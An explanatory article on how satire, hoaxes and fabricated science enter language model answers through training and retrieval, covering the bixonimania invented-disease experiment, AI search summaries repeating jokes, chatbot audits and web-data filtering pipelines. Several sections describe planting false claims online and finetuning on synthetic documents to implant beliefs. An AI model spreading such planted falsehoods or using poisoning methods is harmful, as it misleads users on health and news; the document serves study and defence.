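# Satire, hoaxes and fabricated science in language model training and summarization

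## What are satire, hoaxes and fabricated science to a language model?

A language model is a program that uses the preceding text to assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of a word). Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, until it predicts the next token well across a huge body of text, most of it from the web. Finetuning then continues the training on a smaller set of texts, for instance to make the model follow instructions. Chat assistants and search summaries run on such models, and many also fetch web pages while they answer, which is called retrieval.

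The web contains a good deal of deliberately false text, such as parodies, hoaxes, and papers about experiments that nobody ran. A language model sometimes has little besides the words themselves to tell it what kind of text it is processing, whereas a human reader often has other clues.

### Three kinds of text

The three differ in what the author intends. A satirist expects readers to recognize that the text isn't serious, and the joke fails if they don't. *Speculative Grammarian*, a parody of academic journals, describes itself as the premier scholarly journal of "satirical linguistics", so readers are unlikely to mistake it for a serious journal.

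A hoaxer wants readers to believe the text, at least for a time. In the best-known academic case, the American cultural studies journal *Social Text* published an article in 1996 by Alan Sokal, a physicist at New York University. The article argued that quantum gravity, a still speculative theory of space and time at the smallest scales, has progressive political implications. The editors did not ask a physicist to review it. Three weeks later, Sokal revealed the hoax in a magazine. He explained in *A Physicist Experiments With Cultural Studies* that he wanted to see whether a leading journal would publish an article "liberally salted with nonsense" if it sounded good and flattered the editors' preconceptions. The article presented a New Age notion, the "morphogenetic field", as a cutting-edge theory of quantum gravity, but every work it cited existed and every quotation was accurate.

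A fabricator wants a paper to pass permanently as research. In *Tortured phrases*, Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov (2021) found articles in *Microprocessors and Microsystems*, an established computing journal, that used "counterfeit consciousness" where any specialist would write "artificial intelligence". Some of the articles cited literature that does not exist or reused images without acknowledgement. Cabanac and colleagues suspected that some authors had padded their manuscripts with the output of paraphrasing software. The term "fabricated science" covers papers like these and also papers with no coherent meaning, whether a person or a program wrote them.

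These categories overlap. Sokal's article was a hoax on readers who took it seriously, but he wrote it so that any physics undergraduate would recognise it as a parody. Pranksters have used programs such as SCIgen, which generates meaningless computer-science papers, to embarrass careless publishers, and other academics have used them to lengthen their publication lists. The output is a hoax in the first case and fabricated science in the second, though the words may be identical. The definitions describe what authors were doing, which a model has to infer from the text, if it can.

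### Two routes into an answer

False text of any kind can reach a user's answer through training or through retrieval, and discussions of the subject often confuse the two. In training, the text slightly changes the model's parameters, and the model no longer has the page itself when a user asks a question. In retrieval, a search system finds the page after the user asks and places it in the model's context, which is the text the model can read as it answers. The parameters don't change. Google's search summaries repeated a satirical article's advice to eat rocks through retrieval.

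A user sees the same wrong sentence whether the model learned a hoax in training or retrieved it through search. One rough test is to switch off search and ask again. If the claim disappears, it probably came from a retrieved page. The source affects which remedy will work, because deleting a hoax from a search index immediately stops it from being retrieved but doesn't change a model that has already trained on it.

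How a false claim reaches a model affects how firmly the model holds it. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) gave models the same false claims through either persuasive instructions in the context or finetuning on machine-written documents that treated the claims as true. Both methods led models to use the claims in practical tasks. When challenged directly, the models given instructions often dropped the claims, while the finetuned models mostly kept them unless the claims contradicted basic knowledge.

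A language model can give a wrong answer without drawing on a false text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proved in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a model pretrained on error-free text would still make false statements about facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Blaming an error on a joke or a hoax therefore requires finding the text it came from.

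### Why the training objective has no term for truth

Pretraining minimises one quantity, the loss. In the standard form, which *PretrainRL* (2026) sets out, it is

L(θ) = −Σ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁; θ),

averaged over the documents in the training text. Here xᵢ is the token that actually comes next, the tokens before it are the preceding text, and θ stands for the model's parameters. A high probability on the actual next token gives a low loss. Every symbol refers to the text or to the model. None refers to the world.

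Suppose the only document about left-handed teaspoons is a parody containing the sentence "The left-handed teaspoon was invented in Denmark." Researchers call a question with so little reliable text about it a data void. If a model gives "Denmark" a probability of 0.5, the loss on that word is −ln 0.5, or 0.69. If training raises the probability to 0.9, the loss falls to 0.11. The loss would fall by the same amount if the sentence were true. Kalai and colleagues describe the general problem as "garbage in, garbage out", meaning that large training corpora contain many factual errors, which pretrained models may replicate. They add that later training reduces some of these errors, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

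Most jokes are about subjects that other documents also cover. If a joke says the teaspoon was invented in Denmark and nine other documents say Sweden, the average loss is lowest when the model gives "Sweden" a probability of 0.9 and "Denmark" 0.1. That loss is about 0.33, compared with 0.69 for an even split. The more frequent claim gets the higher probability whether or not it is true, so a hoax copied by forty websites would outweigh two corrections. *PretrainRL* identifies such imbalances in how often claims appear as one of the primary sources of false output.

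Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested whether language models favor correct solutions over equally common wrong ones. He trained small models from scratch on mathematical problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. He then measured the correct solution's share of the total probability given to it and every wrong solution that his error generator could have produced. A model that merely copied frequencies would score 50%. When the errors were random, the correct solution received 59.0% in a model with 86 million parameters. When the errors consistently followed a single false rule, it received between 43.5% and 48.8%, falling below 50% because the false solutions were slightly shorter. The contrast between random and consistent errors held in models of up to about 3 billion parameters.

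Models were somewhat less likely to prefer one false rule that was constructed differently, so consistency does not always protect an error. Frequency also mattered. When 80% of the solutions followed the consistent rule, models preferred it in 90% of comparisons. Krestnikov concludes that training in these settings offers no inherent "truth compass". The models were far smaller than commercial ones and most of the text was synthetic mathematics, so the result is suggestive at best for web text. It does give some reason to worry more about an elaborate, consistent hoax than about scattered mistakes.

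A second counterweight, which may well be more important for satire, is that false statements tend to occur together. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) checked this in news articles in which annotators had judged whether each event really happened. Two event mentions from the same article were both certainly false about twice as often as chance would predict. A model can therefore lower its loss by inferring what kind of document it is processing. For example, a claim that the Earth is flat is more likely after a sentence that calls the moon landing a hoax.

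Ravfogel and colleagues reproduced the effect in a tiny model. Each training example held two subjects, each with an attribute, and the attributes were either both correct or both random. The model first memorised the correct pairs. Later in training, its internal states began to separate true examples from false ones, and after a false first pair it became less confident about the second. "True" here meant only the attribute that appeared most often with a subject. The model got better at predicting unreliable text, including its next falsehood. That is useful if a user asks for a parody, but it helps with a sincere question only if the model answers in the manner of its reliable documents, which the training loss alone does not guarantee.

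Fabricated science is difficult for language models to handle because it imitates reliable documents. Earlier studies that Slocum and colleagues review found that when claims in the training text contradict each other, models favour those that appear more often or come from sources that look trustworthy. A sham paper can look trustworthy because it has an abstract, a methods section and dozens of references, as a real paper does.

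### Which cues survive as plain text

People rely heavily on cues outside the text to recognize satire, hoaxes and fabricated science, and software removes many of these cues when it reduces a web page to a string of words.

| Cue | What a human reader has | What remains in plain text |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher | Masthead, web address, a "satire" label | Only what the article itself mentions |
| Date | 1 April above a news item | Nothing, unless the date stands in the text |
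| Tone | Exaggeration, mock solemnity | All of it |
| Absurdity | A clash with what the reader already knows | All of it, for a reader with the right knowledge |
| Later history | A retraction or a confession | Usually nothing, since it appears in another document |

Of the information missing from training text, the publisher's identity probably matters most. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, point out that people adjust their reading to the source, while models process all documents as equivalent samples. They give the example of Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive. The web contains both a biography of him and the joke that "Tim doesn't cook anymore", and standard pretraining omits the web address that would tell them apart. The researchers put the site's address in front of each document for the first 90% of pretraining.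 A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way needed 33% less data to match the average test performance of one trained normally.

The addresses also affected the model's answers. It got 60.9% of a set of commonsense questions right when the question followed the address of a trivia site, and 53.6% when it followed the address of 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for offensive posts. Gao and colleagues did not test satire, but the result shows that a model can use information about sources when it has any. In retrieval, the search system normally has the address, and the product's designers choose whether to pass it to the model.

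Tone and absurdity remain in the text, but a reader needs more knowledge to recognize them. The editors of *Social Text* had Sokal's full article but lacked the physics to see that it was a hoax. The missing cues, such as the author's reputation, are not always reliable either. In 2009 the sociologist Robb Willer gave students the article and told some that a famous academic had written it and others that a fellow student had. Those who believed the academic had written it rated it higher for quality and even for intelligibility.

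### Belief, calibration and faithfulness

Researchers measuring how such text affects a model need terms that do not depend on what, if anything, the model experiences. The most contentious is "belief", which here means a tendency to answer, reason and act as if a claim were true, and does not imply consciousness. Slocum and colleagues look for three signs of belief: the model uses the claim in related tasks, maintains it when challenged, and represents it internally much as it represents true statements. One of their false claims was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the real figure is 350°F. Repeating the false figure on request would be weak evidence of belief, but writing it into the code for a smart oven when the request doesn't mention it is stronger evidence.

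Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often its answers are right. If a model answers ten questions with 80% confidence in each answer and gets eight right, it is well calibrated. If it gets six right, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points. If it had stated 60% confidence instead, it would be well calibrated with the same four errors. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) notes that models in general can earn a good calibration score and still produce many avoidable errors.

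Kalai and colleagues show that minimizing the pretraining loss tends to make a model calibrated, though later training can undo this. They assume the training text has no errors. If the only training text on a question is a parody, minimizing the loss fits the model's confidence to what the parody says.

Current models vary widely. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 commercial models and scored them by the average squared gap between stated confidence and outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The two best models scored 0.103. Five did worse than 0.1875, the expected score of someone who guesses at random among four options and states 25% confidence. The measure rewards accuracy as well as calibration. A model that always stated 80% confidence and was right eight times out of ten would score 0.16,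 while one that was certain and right every time would score 0.

A summary's factuality is whether its statements are true of the world, and its faithfulness is how accurately it reports its source. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates unfaithfulness with a summary saying that the US Food and Drug Administration rejected the first Ebola vaccine, when the source article reported that the agency approved it in 2019. The two standards rarely conflict when the source is truthful, but they do in a summary of Sokal's article. The statement "physical reality is a social construct" reports the article faithfully but is false. Replacing it with "physical reality exists independently of human beings" would make the statement true but misreport the article.

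There are still good reasons to want faithfulness. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of software that extracts information from clinical notes, which should preserve the symptoms a patient reported even where they conflict with medical knowledge. The researchers also accept a summary that reports the claim intact and adds a separate, explicit disclaimer. A summary of Sokal's article could state its thesis accurately and then warn the reader that Sokal meant it as a parody.

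## What have AI products done with jokes and an invented disease?

In May 2024 Google began showing AI Overviews to everyone in the United States. An AI Overview is a short answer that a language model writes from web pages, and Google places it above the ordinary search links. Within about two weeks, people were sharing an overview that recommended eating rocks. Google's system had taken the recommendation from an article in *The Onion*, an American satirical newspaper, and repeated it as if it were sincere.

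### Three jokes that reached search answers

The overview answered the question "How many rocks should I eat?" Google explained in a blog post that practically nobody had searched for this before the screenshots spread, and that hardly any web page took the question seriously, which made it a data void. But a company that makes geology software had republished the satirical article on its website, and the overview linked to that page, one of the few that addressed the question at all. Without the original publisher as a cue that it was satire, the article looked like something a geologist might have approved.

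Google designed overviews to contain only information that top search results support, and it argued that they therefore don't generally make things up as other language model products might. The rocks answer was false but met that standard, because a top result recommended rocks. Overviews don't always meet it, however. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) mentions research at Washington University in St. Louis that found no support in the cited pages for about one in nine factual claims in Google's overviews. Only a small fraction of the unsupported claims were fabricated, and the rest lacked citations.

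Google announced more than a dozen technical changes. It improved detection of nonsensical questions that shouldn't get an overview, and it limited the use of satire and humour. It also cut back on user-generated content that could mislead, after another overview repeated a suggestion from a discussion forum to use glue to make cheese stick to pizza. For health questions, it tightened the conditions for showing an overview. Google didn't explain in its blog post how the system identifies satire, which is hard once another site has copied the joke. The company also said that a very large number of screenshots were faked, and that some of the more alarming overviews in circulation, such as those on smoking during pregnancy, had never appeared in its search results.

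A year later, in June 2025, Janel Comeau, a comedian from Halifax, Nova Scotia, discovered that AI answers from Google and Meta were citing a satirical article she had written in 2024 for *The Beaverton*, a Canadian parody news site. According to its headline, Cape Breton, an island in the same province, would create a "new, more annoying time zone". Daily Hive's *Google and Meta AI cite satirical article about Canadian time zones* (2025) reproduced the answers. Google's answer put the new zone 12 minutes ahead of mainland Nova Scotia and 18 minutes behind Newfoundland. Meta AI's answer also gave the motive that residents felt ignored, a paraphrase of the mayor's supposed words in Comeau's article.

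This time both products cited the article, so the site's name was available. Their answers repeated the article's numbers without its mockery. The numbers are consistent, since Newfoundland's clocks are 30 minutes ahead of Nova Scotia's. When Daily Hive repeated the search on 11 June, Google's AI answer had disappeared and Comeau's article was the second link. That was probably an improvement for anyone who searched, because the headline reveals the joke. The day before, Olson (2025), in *Cape Breton Island "time zone"*, had passed Comeau's discovery on to a mailing list for the people who maintain the time zone database. Many computers take their local time from this database. He advised the maintainers to be alert for Cape Breton on 1 April 2026.

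The BBC's *Google AI presented my April Fools' story as real news* describes a prank by Ben Black, who runs a community news site called Cwmbran Life. On April Fools' Day in 2020, he reported that Guinness World Records had recognised the Welsh town of Cwmbran for having the most roundabouts per square kilometre. He had made up the figure and a resident's quotation. He marked the story as a prank that afternoon, but the next day he found that a national news website had copied it, and he could not get the copy removed. When he searched for his old pranks on 1 April 2025, Google's AI presented the record as real.

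Black could correct only his own page. A screenshot of the search shows an article from a learner-driver website beneath the overview, so Google's system may have relied on a copy that never included the correction. By then the claim was on at least two other sites. Software that counts agreement between pages would have treated them as confirmation, even though every version came from the same joke.

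Black was looking for his own story when he found the error, and few people ask whether Cape Breton has its own time zone. Cases like these show that the failure happens but not how often, and they involve claims that would do little harm to anyone who believed them.

### The invention of bixonimania

A more elaborate case began as a teaching aid. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, wanted to show her students how text on the open web ends up in chatbots' answers. She described the project in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*. She invented an eye condition, a scientist to study it and a university to employ him, then planted mentions of the disease in a few places online. She did not expect much to come of it, and thought some filter would keep out the preprints, which are papers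 that authors post online before peer review.

The invented disease was bixonimania, a pink discoloration of the eyelids that blue light from screens supposedly causes. The name hinted that the disease was fake, since doctors use the ending "-mania" for psychiatric conditions. Two posts on the blogging site Medium introduced it in March 2024. The first preprint, *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024), appeared on the free server Preprints.org on 26 April. It described a program that could recognise the disease in photographs with 92% accuracy. The second, *Bixonimania* (2024), followed on 6 May and reported a randomised trial in which four weeks of blue light made people's eyelids pinker. The lead author of both was Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, whose name, according to Osmanovic Thunström, translates as "the Lying Loser".

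People who retell the story emphasize how obvious the fakery was. Anyone who read either paper in full would have noticed it, but the signs were spread unevenly.

| Part of the paper | First preprint | Second preprint |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Only the name of the disease | An "r-BS design" |
| Abstract | "Blue light" of 500–700 nanometres, which is really green to red | The same wavelengths, and skin types "Q and Z" on a scale that runs from I to VI |
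| Methods and results | "this entire paper is made up" | "Fifty made-up individuals" |
| Funding and thanks | The Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation, and a laboratory aboard the USS Enterprise | The same foundation, and two characters from a television comedy |

The abstract of the first preprint contains no joke that a general reader would catch, though a physicist might object to the wavelengths and a doctor to the disease's name. One Preprints.org page for *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* carried the abstract and citation details without the paper. A program that collected that page got a description of a rare disease affecting 1 in 90,000 people, but none of the confessions in the paper. The absurdity was the cue most likely to give the hoax away, and software or people that read only the abstract missed it.

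The case became widely known on 7 April 2026, when *Nature* published the journalist Chris Stokel-Walker's report on it. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* repeats several of the answers *Nature* had collected from April 2024. Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition". Google's Gemini attributed it to excessive exposure to blue light. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might mean they had it. The Indian news site ThePrint adds that Gemini urged users to see an ophthalmologist and the AI search engine Perplexity gave a prevalence of one in 90,000.

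Whether chatbots mentioned bixonimania depended largely on what users typed. Some questions named the disease, and others asked about discoloured eyelids due to blue light, which is close to its definition. When Osmanovic Thunström described only pink eyelids, the replies began with conjunctivitis and allergies. Bixonimania came up only after she had ruled those out and mentioned long hours at a screen and an interest in blue-light glasses. That is still a bad answer, since the disease doesn't exist, but it doesn't show that chatbots diagnose bixonimania in anyone with sore eyes. A viral thread also exaggerated the story by claiming that ChatGPT had diagnosed 40 million people with the disease. The newsletter aicentral, in *Bixonimania*, traced the figure to OpenAI's estimate of how many people ask ChatGPT about health each day.

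The invented disease also got into *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed medical journal owned by Springer Nature. In November 2024 the journal published *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, in which Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024) reported on 250 patients with dark circles around the eyes (periorbital melanosis, or POM). Patients with severe dark circles spent an average of 6.6 hours a day at screens, compared with 3.1 hours for those with mild ones. When discussing screen use, the researchers wrote that bixonimania "is an emerging form of POM linked to blue light exposure", and cited one of the preprints.

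That sentence left out every remaining cue, including Sideshow Bob and the impossible skin types, and it appeared in a sincere clinical paper beside real measurements that seemed to support it. Osmanovic Thunström believes that the citation made language models treat the disease as more credible. She may be right, but the answers quoted above date from seven months before the *Cureus* paper, and she describes no comparison of answers from before and after it. She also suspects that researchers cite such papers because they let AI tools compile their references, though careless people did so long before chatbots existed by citing papers they hadn't checked.

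*Cureus* retracted the paper on 30 March 2026, sixteen months after publishing it. According to aicentral, the journal acted after *Nature* contacted it. Preprints.org withdrew *Bixonimania* on 10 April, three days after the *Nature* report, citing "fabricated and non-authentic content". The server has also taken down the other preprint. Both preprints had been online for nearly two years, so any number of systems could have copied them.

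### Had the chatbots learned the disease or looked it up?

Many accounts treat bixonimania as a case of contaminated training data. *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease*, an AI-written entry in the OECD's incident database, calls the false answers a "direct consequence" of the chatbots' training data and the way they generate responses, but offers no evidence that the training data was responsible. Osmanovic Thunström also planned the project around training, specifically around Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages that developers draw on. She points out, though, that chatbots now also take in information from the internet in real time.

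The dates suggest that at least the earliest answers came from web search rather than training. ThePrint dates those answers to mid-April 2024, about a month after the first blog posts. A developer would have had to collect the posts, train a model on them and release it within that month, and this normally takes much longer. Copilot and Perplexity were also built around web search. A search engine can index a new page within days, and because nobody had used the disease's name before March 2024, a search for it would have returned almost nothing but the new pages.

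The same dates complicate the usual account. Preprints.org received the first preprint on 15 April but did not put it online until 26 April. If chatbots were describing bixonimania by the middle of the month, they were probably relying on the blog posts, unless a copy of the preprint was already public somewhere else. Chatbots relying only on the posts would not have had access to the Starfleet acknowledgements or the admission that the paper was made up, which were in the preprints. Anything a chatbot wrote about the disease in 2025, however, could have come from the preprints, the *Cureus* paper or a model that had by then trained on all of them.

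None of the published accounts describes anyone repeating the questions with web search switched off. Even a chatbot with a search tool may not have used it. The Columbia Journalism Review has found that chatbots are inconsistent about when they search the web, so when two users ask the same question, the chatbot may search for one and not the other.

A larger weakness is that the project had no control condition. Osmanovic Thunström could have invented a second, equally plausible disease and published nothing about it. If chatbots had also called that disease intriguing and rare, the preprints would have had little to do with the result. That is plausible, since researchers who put invented medical terms into questions have found that models often elaborate on them. Copilot could have produced its remark from the name alone. Its full sentence began "Bixonimania is indeed", which sounds like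 agreement with something the user had suggested.

Perplexity's figure of one in 90,000 matches the number in the first preprint's abstract. A model that was merely following the user's premise might have called the disease rare, but it would be very unlikely to produce the same number by chance. At least one product was therefore almost certainly using text that Osmanovic Thunström had planted. It is unclear whether the number came from the preprint or from a blog post, and one of the posts was titled "How many people suffer from Bixonimania?"

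The project also had no version of the preprints without the jokes, so nobody can tell whether the jokes made the chatbots more cautious. The jokes may have had no effect, or they may have led some chatbots to disregard the preprints and give unremarkable answers that nobody thought to report.

After the *Nature* report, several chatbots began to describe bixonimania correctly as an invention. This change doesn't show how they had originally picked up the disease, because a product with web search would have started to find *Nature*'s article whatever its model had learned earlier, and some companies may have corrected the answer by hand. No one can now repeat the experiment with the same word, because the data void that made the hoax possible has been filled by a Wikipedia page and a good deal of press coverage, nearly all of which explains that the disease is fake.

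### Tests that count the failures

People noticed these four errors because they were funny or alarming, but they rarely record the times a chatbot recognises a joke. To measure how often such products fail, a tester has to choose the false claims in advance and count every answer. NPR, the American public broadcaster, did this in July 2026 with NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods, and published the results at the end of August.

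NewsGuard picked 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or actors aligned with them had spread since December 2025. The testers wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the falsehood was true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. They put all 30 questions to six chatbots with web access: ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude. NPR also entered the questions into four search engines and collected the AI summaries that Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo displayed. To count as a debunking, an answer had to challenge the falsehood at the start, analyse the claim or its sources accurately in the body, and reach the right conclusion.

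The chatbots met that standard about three quarters of the time. All of them rejected the premise about the monastery, and Gemini attributed the claim to a Russian disinformation campaign. The search summaries did worse but still debunked most of the claims overall. Google's AI Overviews appeared for all but three of the questions and were right most of the time. Bing displayed summaries for fewer than half of the questions, and most of those failed.

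NPR also compared the AI products with ordinary search links, using a more lenient standard. An AI answer failed only if it did not challenge the falsehood at all, and a page of search results failed only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood uncritically. Search links failed more often than chatbots but less often than AI summaries. The comparison is useful because the anecdotes alone could lead readers to assume that people were better off before AI products. Someone who searched for the Cwmbran record in 2021 would presumably have found the national news site's copy and believed it.

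Some answers were neither successes nor outright failures, and NPR called them muddled. Asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed illegally in France after medical treatment there, Meta AI attributed the claim to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had published no such story. Pro-Russian websites had circulated a video that imitated the magazine. In its sixth paragraph, Meta AI added that it could find no official confirmation. As with the bixonimania preprints, a reader who got that far would have been better informed than one who stopped at the top.

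Google objected that the questions were rare and unrepresentative of normal use, and that many of the answers marked as failures gave useful context and links. The first objection is fair if the aim is to estimate how often an ordinary user meets a falsehood. It is less persuasive as a defence, because Google had explained the rocks answer the same way, and rare questions are the most likely to fall into a data void. Microsoft responded more practically, by no longer producing summaries for the questions they had failed.

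NPR's test covered propaganda, and chatbots might do better or worse on satire. NewsGuard's researchers had already fact-checked every story in the test, whereas nobody thinks to write a rebuttal of a joke about time zones. That difference probably matters a good deal, because a working paper by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich, cited by NPR, found that AI tools are wrong more often where questionable sources are common and reliable ones are scarce. But satire contains exaggeration that a model can detect, while propagandists try to sound like the news.

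The result also cannot be compared with NewsGuard's earlier audits to show a trend, because those audits used other claims and a different set of products. A year earlier, NewsGuard (2025) found that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims about controversial news topics 35% of the time, up from 18% the year before. NPR asked all its questions in English, and in a separate comparison NewsGuard found that people who ask in Mandarin are far more likely to get Chinese false claims.

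Starting in February 2026, reporters at Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, asked ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models a neutral question about each claim they were checking, shortly before publishing their article and again afterwards. In the first five months, Full Fact recorded 39 major errors, 33 before its articles appeared and six after. Most concerned pictures and videos. Grok, ChatGPT and one of the Gemini models accepted a fake photograph of a broken window on a Ryanair plane as real. A Gemini model also falsely claimed that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs, and linked to the sort of fake news articles that Full Fact often debunks as support.

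The analysis does not include the number of questions the reporters asked, so the 39 errors cannot be converted into a failure rate and compared with NPR's. Comparing answers from before and after the fact checks were published is more informative. Every model that had accepted the Ryanair picture corrected itself once the fact check was online. Grok and one Gemini model did the same for an AI-generated image of the Earth, supposedly from the Artemis II moon mission, but two other Gemini models still called it real. Grok dropped an invented quotation from Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then denied that he was the mayor. A reliable page on the subject evidently helps, though a model may not find it or may make a new mistake while using it.

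OpenAI and Google both objected that Full Fact had tested the models through a developer interface instead of the apps most people use. OpenAI added that the questions contained links to social media posts, not the images themselves. This is a serious objection, because a model that cannot open a link has to guess what the picture shows. Google also said that the Gemini models were out of date, and that its consumer website consistently debunked the same claims when the company retested them. But Google ran its retest after Full Fact had contacted it, when the fact checks were already online and Gemini could find them.

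## What happens to such text when training data are prepared?

To train a language model, developers take a web archive such as Common Crawl and discard most of it, because spam, navigation menus and duplicate text make the resulting model worse. Few publish the details. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) note in *The FineWeb Datasets* that companies often treat their methods as trade secrets, and that even some popular "open" models come with little documentation of their data. For most commercial chatbots, outsiders therefore can't check whether anyone screened out satire or retracted papers.

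Two open projects document their steps. FineWeb, from the AI company Hugging Face, is an English dataset of 15 trillion tokens. Dolma 3 is the text used to train Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, and *Olmo 3* (2025) describes how the institute prepared it. Janel Comeau's article about Cape Breton's time zone and the second bixonimania preprint are good test cases because both went online before the institute stopped collecting text in December 2024. Dolma 3 may not contain either, but the published steps show what would probably happen to them.

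### From web page to plain text

Comeau's article would enter the training data through Common Crawl, which stores each page's full code and address. The preprint would more likely enter through the institute's own crawler, which gathered 238 million PDF files, starting mainly from academic sites and paper repositories. The crawler doesn't bypass paywalls, but that wouldn't keep it from the preprint, because Preprints.org has none.

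Software first compares a web page's address with a blocklist of spam and adult sites. This is the only step that removes pages because of who published them. Adding satirical sites to the list would take almost no work and would exclude *The Beaverton*, but not the geology company's copy of *The Onion*'s article about eating rocks. FineWeb's blocklist covers adult content, and *FineWeb2* (2025), which extends the dataset to other languages, starts with the same step.

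Another program then extracts the article from the page. Penedo and colleagues chose one called trafilatura because its output contained less menu text than the plain-text files Common Crawl supplies, and small models trained on that output did better on tests. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023), whose recipe FineWeb partly follows, describes the aim as keeping the main content and ignoring menus, headers and footers. On a satirical site, the masthead and any disclaimer are likely to be in those ignored parts, but a "satire" label inside the article would be kept.

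FineWeb keeps each page's address and a date in separate fields from the text, but developers normally train on the text alone. The date wouldn't help much in identifying April Fools' stories anyway, because it records when Common Crawl visited the page, which may be months after publication.

PDFs need a different tool, which turns laid-out pages into a single stream of text. The institute used its own program, olmOCR. The olmOCR-Bench benchmark includes tests that such programs pass by leaving out running headers and footers. *LightOnOCR* (2026) describes another program, trained to transcribe everything on the page, so its versions scored only between 20 and 31 on those tests. Removing headers makes sense for most purposes, and the pipeline in *Institutional Books* (2026) removed them from 77.3% of its scanned volumes. But publishers often print "RETRACTED" at the top of a page, and a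 program that drops headers may drop that warning too.

The bixonimania preprint would have had no withdrawal notice for text extraction to remove, because Preprints.org withdrew it in April 2026, sixteen months after the crawl ended. The joke in its title and its "made-up individuals" were part of the main text, so extraction should have preserved them.

### Rules and duplicates

What remains goes through a series of filters. These are the stages that web pages pass through on the way into Olmo 3's main training run:

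| Stage | What the software tests | Web documents left |
|---|---|---|
| Crawl | Nothing | 252.6 billion |
| Address and text rules | Blocklisted sites, length, symbols, repetition, spam phrases, English | 38.8 billion |
| Exact duplicates | Identical text | 12.8 billion |
| Near-duplicates | Heavily overlapping text | 9.8 billion |
| Repeated passages | Passages of 500 bytes or more that recur | 9.7 billion |
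| Topic and quality selection | Subject, and resemblance to helpful answers | 3.15 billion |

The text rules are deliberately crude. One of FineWeb's removes a page if no more than 12% of its lines end in punctuation. Penedo and colleagues tested 16 such rules by training small models on the filtered text, and kept the three that raised test scores most. Comeau's article imitates a newspaper and consists of ordinary sentences, so it should pass easily. Under Olmo 3's limits for PDFs, a sham paper should pass too, unless more than 30% of it is tables or more than 20% is numbers.

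At one stage, the institute had Gemma 3, an open language model from Google, check the first page of each PDF for personal information and the first 5,000 characters for the type of document. The model's input would have included the preprint's title, with its "r-BS design", but its instructions concerned privacy, and research papers are meant to be published.

Removing duplicates matters more for hoaxes than it may seem, because it decides which version of a story survives. FineWeb's software computes 112 numerical fingerprints of each document from its five-word sequences and sorts them into 14 groups of eight. Two documents count as duplicates if all eight fingerprints match in at least one group. If the documents share a fraction s of their five-word sequences, the probability of this is

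1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴,

which is 77% when s is 0.75 and 98.8% when s is 0.85.

Suppose Ben Black's story about Cwmbran's roundabouts was 400 words long and he added a 20-word correction at the end. His page and an uncorrected copy would have about 95% of their five-word sequences in common, so the software would almost certainly treat them as duplicates. FineWeb keeps one at random, so the correction survives half the time if there is one uncorrected copy and a third of the time if there are two. Olmo 3 keeps whichever page Common Crawl visited last, whether or not it includes the correction.

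Removing repeated passages could also strip out a satirical site's disclaimer, if extraction had left it in, because a long notice at the foot of every article is the kind of text this step is designed to remove. The software keeps at least one copy of each repeated passage in the dataset, but the other articles may lose theirs.

### What quality classifiers reward

Developers then rank the surviving text with a quality classifier, a small program that gives each document a score. Older versions measured how predictable a text was to a simple language model trained on Wikipedia. Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026) note in *propella-1* that under this method "fluent nonsense scores well", while unconventional but valuable text scores badly.

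FineWeb-Edu, a subset of FineWeb, popularised a newer method. Penedo and colleagues asked Meta's Llama 3 to rate 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for their value in teaching schoolchildren. A page earned points for relevance to school subjects, coherence, clear writing and thorough explanation. None of the five points depended on whether the page was true. The researchers trained a small classifier to imitate these ratings and kept the pages it rated at least 3, which left 1.3 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens. Models trained on this subset scored 57% on a test of school science, compared with 46% for models trained on FineWeb as a whole.

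The classifier can process only 512 tokens at a time, roughly the first page of an article. A false lesson with a good opening could score well even if its writer admitted further down that it was a joke.

Such a classifier might score a fake paper higher than a true forum post. No published test covers exactly that pair, but two measurements suggest it. Penedo and colleagues trained small models on FineWeb and on its filtered subset, FineWeb-Edu, and compared their perplexity, which is roughly the number of words a model is in effect choosing between at each step. Filtering reduced perplexity on academic papers from 12.2 to 10.2 and raised it on Reddit posts from 23.8 to 29.9. The filtered text was evidently closer to papers and further from forums, although the researchers had worded their instructions to keep Llama 3 from favouring highly technical pages.

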